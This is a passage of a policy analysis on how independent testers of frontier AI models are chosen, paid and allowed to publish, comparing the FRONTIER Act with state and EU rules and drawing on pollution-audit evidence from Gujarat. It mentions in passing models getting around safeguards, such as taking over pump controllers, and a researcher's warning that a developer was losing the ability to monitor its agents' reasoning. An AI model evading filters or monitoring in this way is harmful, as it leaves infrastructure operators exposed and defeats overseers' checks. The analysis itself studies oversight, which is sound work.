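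- **Day 14.** The developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommended corrections.
- **Day 21.** The IVO gives the developer a signed opinion on whether those steps are adequate.
- **Day 30.** The developer sends the under secretary a follow-up report containing its safety framework, the main findings and the IVO's opinion. By the same day it publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the original report. It also sends the redacted copy to the US attorney general and to any state attorneys general who have opted in.

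The government would learn of the weakness on day 0, but might not learn until day 30 that the IVO considered the developer's plan inadequate. The follow-up report does not have to include the plan, so the under secretary might receive an opinion on the plan without seeing it. A regulation could require the report to include the plan, and the under secretary could also order a special assessment to check whether the developer had made the corrections.

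The public would know less, because the developer has to publish the IVO's original report but not its own plan or the IVO's opinion of that plan. A utility could read on day 30 that the safeguards were weak and hear nothing official about a fix until the next regular report, which might be six months after the first and take another 30 days to appear.

The IVO might also change its conclusions between regular reports. Suppose it reports on January 1 that a model's safeguards are adequate, then finds a simple way around them on March 1. It must send a supplemental report to the under secretary and the developer within seven days. The developer and the IVO then have a week each to respond, and the developer's response and the IVO's opinion must reach the under secretary within 21 days after the developer receives the supplemental report. But the bill's publication rule covers only regular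 reports, so the January report could stay on the developer's website, apparently still valid, until the end of July.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary of commerce, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive the referral too. The act does not require anyone to warn infrastructure operators, such as those who run pumps. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which outside evaluators would report imminent risks to the Commerce Department by the same deadline, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

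### What a developer may black out

The public copy of an IVO's report can leave out information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, personal privacy or the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms", but only as far as reasonably necessary. It has to describe and justify each omission. The rules for the yearly audit are similar but omit the words "reasonably necessary".

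Allowing redactions to protect "risk-prevention mechanisms" could remove a great deal from a test report. A developer has good reason to hide the exact wording of a filter that blocks requests about pump controllers, since an attacker could use it to get around the filter. But an IVO's whole task is to judge whether such mechanisms work, so a developer could also black out the sentence "the filter failed in 40 of 50 attempts" on the ground that it describes a safeguard.

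Only the under secretary, the US attorney general or a state attorney general who has opted in could ask for a review of an overbroad redaction in an IVO's report. The under secretary would then have 30 days to decide, and could privately compare the public copy with the original. If the developer published on day 30 and an official objected the same day, the decision could come on day 60. A developer that left an improper redaction in place would risk a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

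A utility, journalist or researcher would have to persuade one of these officials to act. The US attorney general could demand the full report, but a state attorney general might have only the redacted copy, because the bill is unclear about which version the states receive. It is hard to argue that a redaction is excessive without knowing what is under it. The bill has no procedure for reviewing redactions in the yearly audit, although the developer must send the under secretary an unredacted copy and the under secretary could write rules on redactions.

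### Records requests and retention

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records and sue if the agency refuses. The FRONTIER Act would exempt IVO reports and their supporting materials, so a journalist who suspected a developer of hiding an embarrassing result could not use a request to find out. The yearly audits get no special exemption, so officials could withhold them only under the ordinary ones, such as the exemption for trade secrets, and would have to defend that decision if the requester sued.

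This exemption has a reasonable purpose, because IVOs will write more frankly and developers will share more if competitors cannot get the file by requesting it. But it would also leave the under secretary's review as the main check on redactions, and a busy or friendly under secretary might conduct few reviews.

Developers and IVOs would have to keep each full assessment, with its supporting materials, for at least five years. A developer must keep each full audit report for as long as it has a frontier model deployed, plus five years. The audit rule suits infrastructure better. If a utility ran the same model for eight years and then had an accident, the IVO might already have destroyed the original test records.

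### Illinois, Massachusetts and California

An Illinois audit report contains nearly the same information as the federal one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives developers slightly less room to redact, because each redaction must be "necessary" and risk-prevention mechanisms are not among the permitted grounds. However, state officials who ask for a report are entitled only to the redacted version. Any unredacted copy they do obtain is exempt from public records requests, as are the auditor's working papers.

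One of the two recipients in Illinois is the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. It already prepares for floods and power cuts, so it would be well placed to warn a water utility. The law lets it share reports of serious AI incidents with other state agencies but has no similar provision for audit findings.

The Massachusetts proposal goes further, because the evaluator would publish the report and the developer would have to link to it. The evaluator would also assess whether the developer had made suitable redactions in its own risk report, which must contain enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the danger. This standard is demanding, and probably a better guide to what should be public than a list of permitted redactions. However, the evaluator would still be the developer's contractor, which could affect what it feels free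 to write.

Under the Massachusetts amendment, each evaluator must also give the attorney general a certificate listing its funding, its pay for the job and its other recent work for the developer. The certificate is much more informative than the federal statement that an IVO has no conflicts, but the amendment does not require anyone to publish it. The amendment also sets no timetable for the developer to respond to an evaluation, so the public might learn about a weakness sooner than under the federal bill but still not know whether anyone had fixed it.

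| Review | Who publishes it | What officials receive | Procedure for challenging redactions | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act audit | Developer, within 30 days | Full copy for the under secretary if there are redactions; redacted copies for attorneys general | None in the bill | While the developer has a frontier model deployed, plus 5 years |
| FRONTIER Act assessment | Developer, within 30 days | Full report for the under secretary, and for the US attorney general on request | Officials only | At least 5 years |
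| Illinois audit | Developer, within 30 days | Redacted copy | None | While a frontier model is deployed, plus 5 years |
| Massachusetts audit | Developer, within 30 days | Redacted copy | None in the amendment | While the model is deployed, plus 5 years |
| Massachusetts evaluation | Evaluator, within 30 days of delivery | No separate copy required | None in the amendment | No period in the amendment |

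California sets rules for audit reports but does not require anyone to commission an audit, so operators will have no report to read if nobody commissions one for a model. Under AB 1405, a report must state the audit's scope and objectives, its results with supporting documents, and measures to fix problems, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, longer than the federal bill would require of IVOs. In September, Governor Newsom ordered officials to meet some of the deadlines in AB 1405 and SB 813 about a year early. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan called outside auditors "essential" to keeping AI safe for critical infrastructure in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

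The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that the July text of the FRONTIER Act would override state rules on outside audits. The federal rule that developers publish the reports would probably replace the Massachusetts rule that evaluators publish them, unless Congress adopted Trahan's November changes.

### What infrastructure operators receive

The FRONTIER Act requires reports from outsiders, but it does not tie them to a model's release or to infrastructure. It does not name any utility, hospital or bank as a recipient, or direct the under secretary to tell CISA about findings that concern operators. An official who wanted to pass on a warning anyway would have to avoid disclosing trade secrets, because federal law makes it a crime for government employees to do so without authorisation.

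An operator needs much less than the full report. The pumping station's operator would need to know only which makes of controller the model took over, which settings made that possible, and what staff could do that evening. They might take the controllers off the public internet, change the passwords and check that someone on each shift can run the pumps by hand.

Several existing channels could carry such a warning.

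CISA already publishes advisories about flaws in industrial equipment, usually after the manufacturer has had time to prepare a fix. If a manufacturer does not respond, CISA can publish as early as 45 days after first trying to reach it. This process suits tests in which a model discovers a new flaw in a controller, because the flaw needs fixing whichever model found it. It is less suitable for weaknesses in a model's own safeguards, since a water utility cannot install a fix for another company's chatbot. Publishing test results would also add to CISA's workload. Josh Gottheimer wants Congress to check that the agency has enough staff, and Senate appropriators proposed extra money and staffing protections for it in November, according to MeriTalk.

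Most infrastructure sectors also have an information sharing and analysis centre, a members' organisation that circulates warnings. WaterISAC serves water utilities, and electricity, health care and finance have their own centres. They mark messages with traffic-light labels that show who may see them: red for named recipients only, amber for the recipient's organisation and clients who need to know, green for the wider community, and clear for anyone. The centres can explain a technical finding in terms that plant staff understand. But the country has about 50,000 community water systems, and many of the smallest do not belong to a centre.

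Developers could also use a legal category called protected critical infrastructure information, which Congress created in 2002. If a company voluntarily gives the government information about threats to infrastructure, officials must withhold it from responses to federal and state records requests, and its use in civil lawsuits is restricted. The government can still base a warning on it if the warning conceals the source and any proprietary details. The protection covers only voluntary submissions, so it might not cover an IVO report that the law required a developer to obtain. The developer could volunteer a separate technical summary, or Congress could extend the protection to compulsory reports.

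The AI Cyber Defense Act, a bill introduced in October, would bring AI companies and infrastructure operators together in a roundtable. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, the roundtable would write voluntary standards for using AI in cyber defence, and NIST would have a year after setting it up to publish them. Its members might later exchange warnings, but a group that works on that timetable cannot be the main way to warn a utility about a threat that is a week away.

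Under European law, test results will reach the operator more directly. From December 2, 2027, a company that supplies high-risk AI for a water or power system will have to give the buyer instructions stating how accurate and robust the system was in testing, and which known circumstances could make it less so. The supplier must keep its technical documentation for ten years. Operators in Europe will get more useful information than those in America, but it will come from the company selling the product.

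### Publishing results without helping attackers

The best argument for publishing most of a report is that nobody has a complete list of the people who need it, because the same pump controller might be in a town waterworks, a brewery and a hospital basement. Publication also lets other testers find mistakes and utilities compare models before buying one.

A public report could also help attackers. Technical details would save them work, and an attacker with a capable model may need only a short description to reconstruct the rest. Even a report without technical details could show attackers which model to buy, for example by naming a version that is still on sale and helps users attack pump controllers.

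People who find flaws in ordinary software usually tell the manufacturer first and publish when there is a fix or after an agreed period. The FRONTIER Act's 30 days run from the delivery of the report, whether or not the developer has fixed anything. The developer could use the public safety exception to redact a dangerous passage in the meantime, but the bill would not require it to restore the passage once the danger had passed.

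The usual compromise is to give different readers different amounts of detail. For the pumping station, it might work like this:

- The under secretary, CISA and the controller's manufacturer get everything, including the steps of the attack.
- Operators get the affected makes and settings, the protective steps, and the signs of an attack to look for in their logs.
- The public gets the number of attempts and successes, the test conditions, any limits on the tester's access, and the state of the corrections. The public copy names the version once the developer has fixed or withdrawn it.

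A warning sent to thousands of utilities will probably leak. The traffic-light labels are not legally binding, and many utilities are public bodies that have to answer records requests under state law. The operators' version should therefore contain only information that would do little harm if an attacker read it. For example, it can tell operators to take a particular make of controller off the internet, but it should leave out the command that gives access to the controller.

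Someone also has to decide which details each reader sees, and a developer has a reason to label embarrassing results dangerous. The IVO could prepare all three versions, and the under secretary could settle disagreements before publication. This would take some of the 30 days and require officials who can tell a useful warning from instructions, but they could catch excessive redactions before anyone relied on the public version.

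## How does it affect the review if the developer chooses and pays the tester?

A developer that chooses and pays its tester gives the tester a reason to be lenient. In pollution auditing, this arrangement often produced false reports. The evidence from AI is thinner and mostly shows pressure on testers rather than false results. The FRONTIER Act, the Illinois law and the Massachusetts proposal all require some outside review but let the developer pick the reviewer. None of the three requires that review before release or specifically for infrastructure.

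### How a developer can influence a tester

Suppose a developer has to hire an IVO to judge whether its model could help someone take over the controllers at a pumping station. If the developer knows that one IVO has been easier on other companies, it can affect the result before any work begins by hiring that one, even if everyone at the IVO is honest. Over several years, the strict IVOs would lose work and the lenient ones would grow.

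The crudest way for a developer to influence a review through the fee is to pay only for a good result, which Illinois forbids. A flat fee removes that problem, but the tester still has a reason to please the developer, who may hire it again. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would report at least every six months, so one client could provide income for years. A low fee can also distort a review by limiting how many tests the IVO can afford to run.

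A developer can also influence testers it does not pay, because it controls their access to the model and the time they have with it. A tester who has embarrassed the company might get fewer days next time, slower answers to questions, or only the version that customers use. According to Hatheway, organisations without a relationship with the AI companies often cannot get full access.

The contract may also let the developer decide which findings become public. If the tester needs approval to publish, the developer can delay the report or bargain over its wording. A tester that sells the developer other services has a separate conflict of interest. A consulting firm might earn $500,000 for reviewing a developer's safeguards and $20 million for helping the same developer sell its models to utilities. Even with a faultless review contract, the firm could lose the $20 million in other work if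 its findings displease the developer.

Staff who move between developers and testers bring useful knowledge, but someone who hopes to work for a company may not want to offend it. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, includes a conflict-of-interest checklist in its AEF-1 standard. The checklist covers whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that this misses a person who left the company last month or is discussing a job there.

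METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic included an evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist answer was still "No". METR disclosed the talks itself, so readers of the full report could take them into account. Another METR employee worked on a report that covered OpenAI soon after leaving the company, and Bak-Coleman found no sign of that in the report's checklist. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks its authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months. A similar rule would be a small burden on AI testers, since it would not stop anyone from doing the work.

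A tester with ties to a developer's competitor could be too harsh. In November OpenAI announced that Goodfire, an AI research company, would be one of its embedded assessors, who work inside OpenAI. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns a stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the work. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

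Free computing credits are harder to classify. METR uses developers' credits for its general research and engineering as well as for evaluations. It would turn down $5,000 from an OpenAI engineer, but it accepted OpenAI credits worth far more than that for the Hugging Face investigation. Unlike cash, the credits can't be used for staff members' personal spending. But a tester that needs them to do its work depends on the company that provides them.

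Money can also reach testers indirectly. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps how wealthy investors in AI companies fund charities that in turn fund evaluators. METR counts something as a conflict if a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less, and Bak-Coleman thinks many of these ties would meet that standard. The paper does not show that any donor changed a result, but the ties it documents are a good reason not to assume that a tester is independent because it takes no fees.

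### A simple model of when leniency pays

A tester who cared only about money would be lenient if the expected gain exceeded the expected loss:

*r* × *V* > *q* × *L*

Here *V* is the value of future contracts with the developer, and *r* is how much leniency raises the tester's chance of getting them. *q* is the chance that someone catches the tester being lenient, and *L* is what the tester then loses.

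Suppose, for illustration, that future contracts with the developer are worth $5 million to the tester and that leniency raises the chance of renewal by 40 percentage points. The expected gain from leniency is then $2 million. If the tester has a 10 per cent chance of getting caught and would lose $10 million, the expected loss is $1 million, so leniency is profitable. If the chance of getting caught rises to 25 per cent, the expected loss is $2.5 million, and leniency is unprofitable. The expected gain and loss are equal if the chance is 20 per cent, or if it stays at 10 per cent and the tester would lose $20 million.

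The chance of getting caught is probably the weakest part of the defence against lenient AI testing. A tester can be lenient without falsifying anything, by choosing an easier simulated pumping station, stopping after 30 attempts, or describing a serious weakness as "an area for improvement". Someone who repeats the test and gets a worse result may not be able to tell leniency from bad luck or a reasonable difference in method.

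A shortage of testers could have the opposite effect. If a developer cannot easily find another IVO, the current one is less likely to lose its contract over a strict report, so *r* is smaller. *r* could even be negative if a developer wants a reviewer known for strictness, perhaps to satisfy an insurer or a large utility.

The model also works for a tester that takes no fees if *V* stands for the value of future access. But it leaves out conscience and assumes that a lenient tester knows it is being lenient.

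### The trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a two-year randomised trial of 473 industrial plants, mostly textile factories, in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the trial, which the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator. Gujarat had required audits of plants that could pollute heavily since 1996, and each plant chose and paid a private auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

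The rules looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. A plant that submitted no audit could lose its water and electricity.

For the trial, the researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new four-part system and left 240 under the old one.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
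2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900 at the time.
3. Engineers from independent colleges returned without notice to measure 20 per cent of the readings again, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter got about $700 per audit and the most accurate half about $1,050.

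Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took measurements at some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants were within the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gas, but the engineers found that 59 per cent of the plants were over it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit. 73 per cent of them fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, the auditors overstated the share of readings within the legal limits by 29 percentage points.

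Plants under the old system paid an average of about $480 for an audit, but doing one properly at a textile factory cost about $800, so some auditors probably never took all the measurements. Plants may also have run more cleanly on the days they expected the auditor, since both sides arranged visits in advance. That could explain some of the gap, but not why so many readings fell just below the limit.

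Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned them to, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Duflo and colleagues cite an older argument from psychology that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Even if that is true, better incentives made a large difference.

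The new system did not make reporting fully honest. Its auditors still reported 39 per cent of particulate readings as just below the limit, while the engineers found only 14 per cent in that range.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties, made most of the cuts, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few plants under the old system with extremely high readings, and capping the most extreme values reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The evidence that auditors became more honest is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much pollution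 fell.

The researchers tested all four parts together, so they could not measure how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped, but they did not randomise that change separately. Some evidence also suggests that auditors became more accurate at plants under the old system soon after engineers checked their work.

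Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the Gujarat reform support one another. If the plant still chooses its auditor, it can look for a lenient one even when a central fund pays, and auditors can still benefit from a reputation for leniency even when engineers check their work. Gujarat is therefore not evidence that routing the developer's fee through a public account would work on its own.

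### Credit ratings, and what carries over to AI

Companies that issue bonds commonly choose and pay the agency that rates those bonds. Siegel-Singh told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits risk repeating the mistakes made before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could in effect shop for a rating.

A 2011 comparison by the economists Strobl and Xia, which Duflo and colleagues cite, supports the concern. It covered companies rated by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The two ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, as the model predicts when *V* rises. Nobody assigned the agencies at random, though, so valuable clients might have differed in other ways too. Two American laws, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, restrict the other services that auditors and rating agencies can sell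 to the companies they examine.

The incentive carries over to AI fairly directly. An IVO, like a Gujarat auditor, would have a client that chose it, paid it and could replace it. Gujarat also shows that certifying auditors, threatening to strike them off and making them rotate may not be enough. The FRONTIER Act's licence could easily have the same weakness if the government rarely checked an IVO's work.

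The size of the bias among Gujarat's auditors cannot be used to estimate the bias among AI testers. A frontier developer can afford the full cost of a review, so its tester has less reason to invent data than an auditor whose fee would not cover the laboratory work. AI testers are also few and well known, and other researchers read their reports closely. But in Gujarat, a second engineer could measure the same pollutant at the same pipe and compare the result with a legal limit. There is no such limit for a model's ability to attack a pumping station, and competent testers disagree about how to measure that ability. AI testers may therefore lie less than the Gujarat auditors did, but have more room to be lenient without anyone being able to prove it.

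Frequent checks also deter an auditor more when it has many clients. An auditor that falsified results at ten plants, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of a check, would have an 89 per cent chance of being checked at least once. An IVO that had one client and falsified both of its reports in a year would have a 36 per cent chance. To deter IVOs equally, a government would have to check a much larger share of their reports.

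Honest reports might also have less effect in AI than they did in Gujarat, where the dirtiest plants cut their pollution because the regulator could fine them or shut them down. The FRONTIER Act sets no penalty for leaving weaknesses in place, although later rules could require developers to fix them.

### What AI evaluators and developers disclose

No study yet measures bias in paid AI evaluations. The only evidence so far is what evaluators and companies have said about how they deal with each other. A good study would compare reviews of the same models by testers the developers chose and testers someone else assigned, then repeat some of the tests.

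Bauer-Kahan said on Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had told her they watch their words, and she asked what they were leaving unsaid to keep their access and contracts. She named no evaluator and described no altered finding, so her account is evidence that some evaluators feel pressure, but it doesn't show how that pressure affects their reports.

OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood Research's report on the Hugging Face break-in, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they stood by the findings. But they said that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after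 serious incidents, and that this had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting.

This is probably the clearest evidence of influence on an AI review, and it involves a tester that refuses company money. The influence had limits, since the report still made the scale of the attack public. The investigation also shows how much a review depends on the company's cooperation. The researchers planned two days at OpenAI but spent six there over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. If OpenAI had held them to two days, they would have written the report without those transcripts.

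Evaluators disagree about whether to take fees from developers. METR does not, but Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says Apollo generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay a fair market price. Apollo refuses any payment that depends on the result, and accepts no grants or investments from those companies outside the evaluation contracts. Staff with a financial interest in a company cannot work on its evaluation. These rules deal well with bribes and gifts, but they don't remove the incentive to please a company in the hope of another contract.

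The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a public letter signed by more than 200 people, would allow evaluators to accept ordinary fees from AI companies. Its conditions include that AI companies do not own or govern the evaluators who work inside them, that the evaluators have no other significant business with those companies, and that funding continues after an unflattering report. Neither Apollo's contracts nor free credits can guarantee such funding. The conditions are voluntary and do not mention infrastructure.

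The sharpest disagreement is over who controls publication. The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control, except for temporary redactions for a short list of reasons. Dario Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI agreed days later. Yet two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. By October 8, according to one of them, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

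Both companies dispute parts of that account. Anthropic said evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish, but it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it does not seek approval over the full text, but it redacts confidential information and allows evaluators to say whether it made major redactions. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

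Anthropic's distinction between old and new evaluators could matter a great deal for infrastructure, because an engineering firm that knows pump controllers has probably never worked with a frontier developer. It would therefore be one of the new firms whose reports need approval, and it would have the least experience arguing about what has to be secret. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem by requiring an IVO to send its full report to the government and the developer at the same time.

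Developers have secrets to protect, and they worry that embedded evaluators might take them to a rival. One proposal is to have company staff watch evaluators as they work, and another is to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second could make evaluators more dependent on the developer, because an evaluator with only one client has more to lose by upsetting it.

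Confidentiality can also keep a tester quiet between reports. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a policy under which staff may comment on developers only from public information, except in official communications. If a METR researcher learned in private testing that a developer's public claim about its safeguards was misleading, the researcher could not correct the claim in an interview. The policy is sensible because many developers would share much less without such rules, but utilities should not take an evaluator's silence as agreement.

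### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A developer can also influence a review through its employees, because testers rely on them for explanations and documents. In October 2026 it became public that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

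The other two gave different accounts. Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies doing. Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she previously had access for her work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

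OpenAI denies punishing the three researchers for speaking out. It said an investigation had found that all three broke clear policies on sensitive information, and Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that it called this a "breach of trust". It told NPR, whose story KJZZ carried, that the researchers had violated policies repeatedly and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said it agreed with their recommendations, including keeping its commitment to outside evaluators. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

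OpenAI has not published enough detail for outsiders to decide who is right. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, is sceptical of the company but accepts that it could have legal and practical reasons for saying little even if its case is good. METR's report on the break-in came out in August, so the dismissals cannot have affected it. OpenAI also kept using outside assessors, and announced its first embedded assessments in November.

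The effect on later reviews could be harder to see. If OpenAI's account is correct, staff still need to know how helping a tester differs from mishandling information. The three researchers asked the company to explain this clearly. Until it does, a cautious employee may answer only the question a tester asks and not mention an alert that nobody followed up, so even a tester free to publish anything might never hear of it.

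## Which rules would make testers more independent?

The FRONTIER Act, Illinois, California and Massachusetts all let the developer choose its tester. Their independence rules are mostly about money. They let a tester take a fee, but usually not one that depends on the result, and they forbid some other ties. Stronger rules would let someone else choose and pay the tester, or have a second body repeat some of the work. Other industries have tried most of these options, with mixed results.

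### What the FRONTIER Act requires

The FRONTIER Act treats the yearly auditor and the IVO differently, and the bill itself sets the auditor's rules. Under the U.S. House text, a developer may not retain an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the audit's result.

The bill does not define "financial interest". Owning shares in the developer would clearly count. It is less clear whether an auditor would have a financial interest if it earned $20 million a year helping the developer sell models to utilities, or if it ran on free computing credits from the developer. The clause also covers only the two organisations, so if the lead auditor were negotiating for a job at the developer, the audit report would have to disclose the conflict, but the audit could go ahead.

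IVOs would do more important work than auditors, but the under secretary of commerce for AI security has yet to write most of the rules for them. Those rules must require IVOs to report where their money comes from and to check their staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. The bill bans result-based fees for auditors but not for IVOs. That is probably an oversight, and the under secretary could correct it by regulation.

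An IVO's licence would also depend on its independence from the AI industry as a whole. This could cover ties to investors and competitors, which the auditor's rule does not mention. But taken literally, it would exclude every IVO, because they all depend on fees from AI companies. Suppose one IVO reviews all six developers that need one, for equal fees and with no other income. It would get about 17 per cent of its income from each. The international ethics code for accountants calls for extra safeguards when one listed client provides more than 15 per cent of a firm's fees for two years running. Even this IVO would exceed that threshold, and an IVO with two clients would far exceed it.

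The Government Accountability Office (GAO) would cover independence in its yearly reports on the IVO market. The first would be due a year after the bill became law. At that point, developers might still have six months or more to hire an IVO, so the GAO could have almost no finished assessments to review.

### The state and European clauses

The Illinois General Assembly worded its rule for auditors almost the same way as the FRONTIER Act, and also left "financial interest" undefined. An opinion piece in The Korea Times argues that the clause shuts out many specialist AI laboratories because they have research relationships with developers. That probably goes too far. A research grant might be a financial interest, but unpaid joint research is not obviously one. Legislators expected specialists to do some of the work. State representative Daniel Didech pointed to small "boutique firms" as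 well as the big accounting firms, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

California's AB 1405 has the most detailed rules. According to the text on CalMatters, an auditor cannot take a job if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. An ordinary fee alone does not count. The auditor also cannot review its own work, such as a safety control it designed for the company. Nobody on the audit may look for a job at the company during the audit, and the auditor cannot assign anyone who worked there on the same subject in the previous 12 months. The rule against looking for a job would have kept METR's evaluator off the Anthropic assessment described earlier if that assessment had been a compliance audit under this law.

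An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from joining the company within 12 months after the audit, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis. Legislators dropped that rule, so an auditor can negotiate a job with the company as soon as the audit ends.

California's other law, SB 813, lets an IVO charge a market rate to the company it assesses but forbids fees that depend on the result. Under the text on GovBuddy, the state must consider whether an IVO is free of "operational or management dependence" on that company. That clause doesn't mention financial dependence, but the text does require that financial relationships not affect the IVO's judgement.

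The Massachusetts amendment would end testers' financial dependence on developers, but only if the state establishes another source of funding. Until then, a developer could pay its tester. The attorney general would provide government money or arrange a funding pool, if legislators appropriated funds for it. The attorney general could also publish ratings of testers, based partly on their record of finding serious risks, which might give testers a financial reason to be strict. But the ratings could also take account of feedback from developers, which would let a developer punish a strict tester.

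Developers would probably pay for the first evaluations because the pool would come late. Evaluations would start on January 1, 2027 under the amendment, but the attorney general would have a year to prepare the plan.

| Rule | Fee that depends on the result | Other business with the developer | Staff with ties to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act auditor | Banned | No "financial interest", a term the bill does not define | Audit report discloses conflicts |
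| FRONTIER Act IVO | Left to federal rules | Left to federal rules | IVO checks its own staff |
| Illinois auditor | Banned | No "financial interest", also undefined | Audit report discloses conflicts |
| California AB 1405 | No specific ban | Banned if likely to impair judgement | No job talks during the audit; 12-month gap for some former employees |
| California SB 813 | Banned | IVO must manage conflicts | IVO must manage conflicts |
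| Massachusetts amendment | Banned | No financial dependence; tester certifies recent work | Report discloses conflicts |

The EU's AI Act bars notified bodies from consulting work that could conflict with their independence, and requires them to be independent of both the supplier and its competitors. The supplier still normally chooses the body. Of these rules, only the European ones require outside review before sale, but they don't currently require it for AI in infrastructure.

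### Banning other services

A ban on testers selling other services to the developers they test stops a developer from rewarding a lenient tester with a consulting contract. The best-known ban of this kind is in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the energy company Enron collapsed. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. The act bars auditors of public companies from selling those clients eight kinds of service, including bookkeeping and the design of financial computer systems. Auditors can still sell tax advice if the client's audit committee approves it first.

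A similar rule for AI would stop an IVO from advising a developer on safeguards, helping to train its models or marketing them to utilities. It would need to cover sister companies, or a consulting firm could avoid it by setting up a separate testing business. The rule would be hardest on small laboratories, which may need the consulting income and learn a good deal from the work.

Computing credits need a separate rule. If the law banned them entirely, testers might have to spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing for one investigation. The law could instead require developers to include the computing needed for a review in the tester's access, and forbid credits for anything else. The review fee could still give testers a reason to please the developer, just as Andersen's $25 million audit fee alone might have been enough reason to keep Enron happy.

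### Rotation

Rotation limits how much future income a tester can expect from one client. Sarbanes-Oxley requires the partner in charge of an audit to hand over after five years, though the firm can stay. The EU generally requires listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, with extensions in some cases.

Changing firms is expensive because the new auditor has to learn the business. When the GAO studied mandatory rotation in 2003, most large accounting firms expected a new auditor's first year to cost over 20 per cent more than later years. The extra cost would probably be higher for AI, since a new IVO may need months to understand how a developer's monitoring works, and it might miss problems during that time. With only three IVOs in the market, a developer would also soon have to return to one it had already used.

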